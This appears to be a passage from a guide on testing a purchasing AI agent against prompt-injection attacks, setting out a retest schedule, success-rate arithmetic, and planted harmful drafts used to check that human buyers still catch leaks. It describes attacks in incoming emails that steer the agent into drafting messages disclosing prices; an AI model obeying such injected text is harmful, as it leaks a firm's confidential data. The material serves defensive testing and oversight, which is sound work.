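Sometimes finishing the tests before switching to a new version takes too long. Suppose a published attack steers the current version 40 percent of the time, and a quick test of the successor yields 3 successes in 100 varied attempts. If the attempts were independent, the successor's rate is very probably below 8 percent. The firm should switch at once and finish the tests afterwards, with the gateway set to hold every message that contains a price.

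### A retest schedule for the purchasing agent

The pump maker's schedule combines frequent automatic checks with rarer tests that involve people. The limits are invented, but they follow from the arithmetic above.

| When | What the firm tests | Who takes part | What calls for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every working day | 20 attacks that each work about half the time, five runs each, on a copy with fixed memory | Software only | Fewer than 40 or more than 60 successes, two days running |
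| Before a new model, prompt, tool or filter | All stored attacks on both versions, 50 new ones, and a week of ordinary enquiries | Software, and a person who reads the drafts | A possible worsening of more than 6 points, or fewer enquiries answered |
| Every month | 1,000 live emails through the frozen twin, and new notes in the agent's memory | One of the security staff | A gap well above the twin's own variation, or a note with no reliable source |
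| Every month | Five saved harmful drafts among the real ones | The six buyers | A hit rate clearly below 93 percent |
| Every six months | The two-week trial, with new attackers and accounts | Buyers and defenders | An upper limit on leaks above 3 percent |

The firm runs the daily check to detect silent updates by the provider. Attacks that work about half the time are the most sensitive to small changes in the model, and either a rise or a fall in their success rate means that something has changed. The 20 attacks in the check pass through the provider's servers every day, so the firm keeps them separate from its withheld attacks.

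The limit is 6 points because the firm's stored attacks can't rule out a much smaller worsening. The 300 emails give about as much information as 125 independent ones, and if two versions differ on 8 percent of them, a paired test can rule out a worsening of about 6 points. If attacks steered the agent 16 percent of the time instead of 10, and the buyers still stopped 93 percent of the harmful drafts, leaks would rise from 0.7 to about 1.1 percent. The firm can accept that increase for now and tighten the limit as it adds new attack ideas.

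The half-yearly trial should use a new design as well as new attackers. Sixty accounts sending five emails each would count as about 214 independent attempts, if emails from the same account are as alike as assumed earlier. Two disclosures in 300 emails would then put the upper limit on the disclosure rate at about 2.5 percent, low enough to support the claim that the first trial could not support.

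The monthly planted drafts test whether the buyers have become less attentive. Approval logs alone can't show this because, as Richard and colleagues note, approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They recommend recording what operators reject and why. Planted drafts help distinguish the two causes, because even a reliable agent gives a buyer no reason to approve a draft that contains a rival's price. Five a month makes 30 in six months, or about one in every 1,500 messages. A fall from the 28 stopped in the trial to 21 of these 30 would happen by chance about one time in 50.

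After a model update, the saved drafts no longer represent what the buyers will see. The firm should instead plant harmful drafts from the new model's own replay. Until the buyers have judged about 30 of these, the 93 percent catch rate applies only to the old model's drafts, and the gateway should keep holding prices that the new model tries to send.
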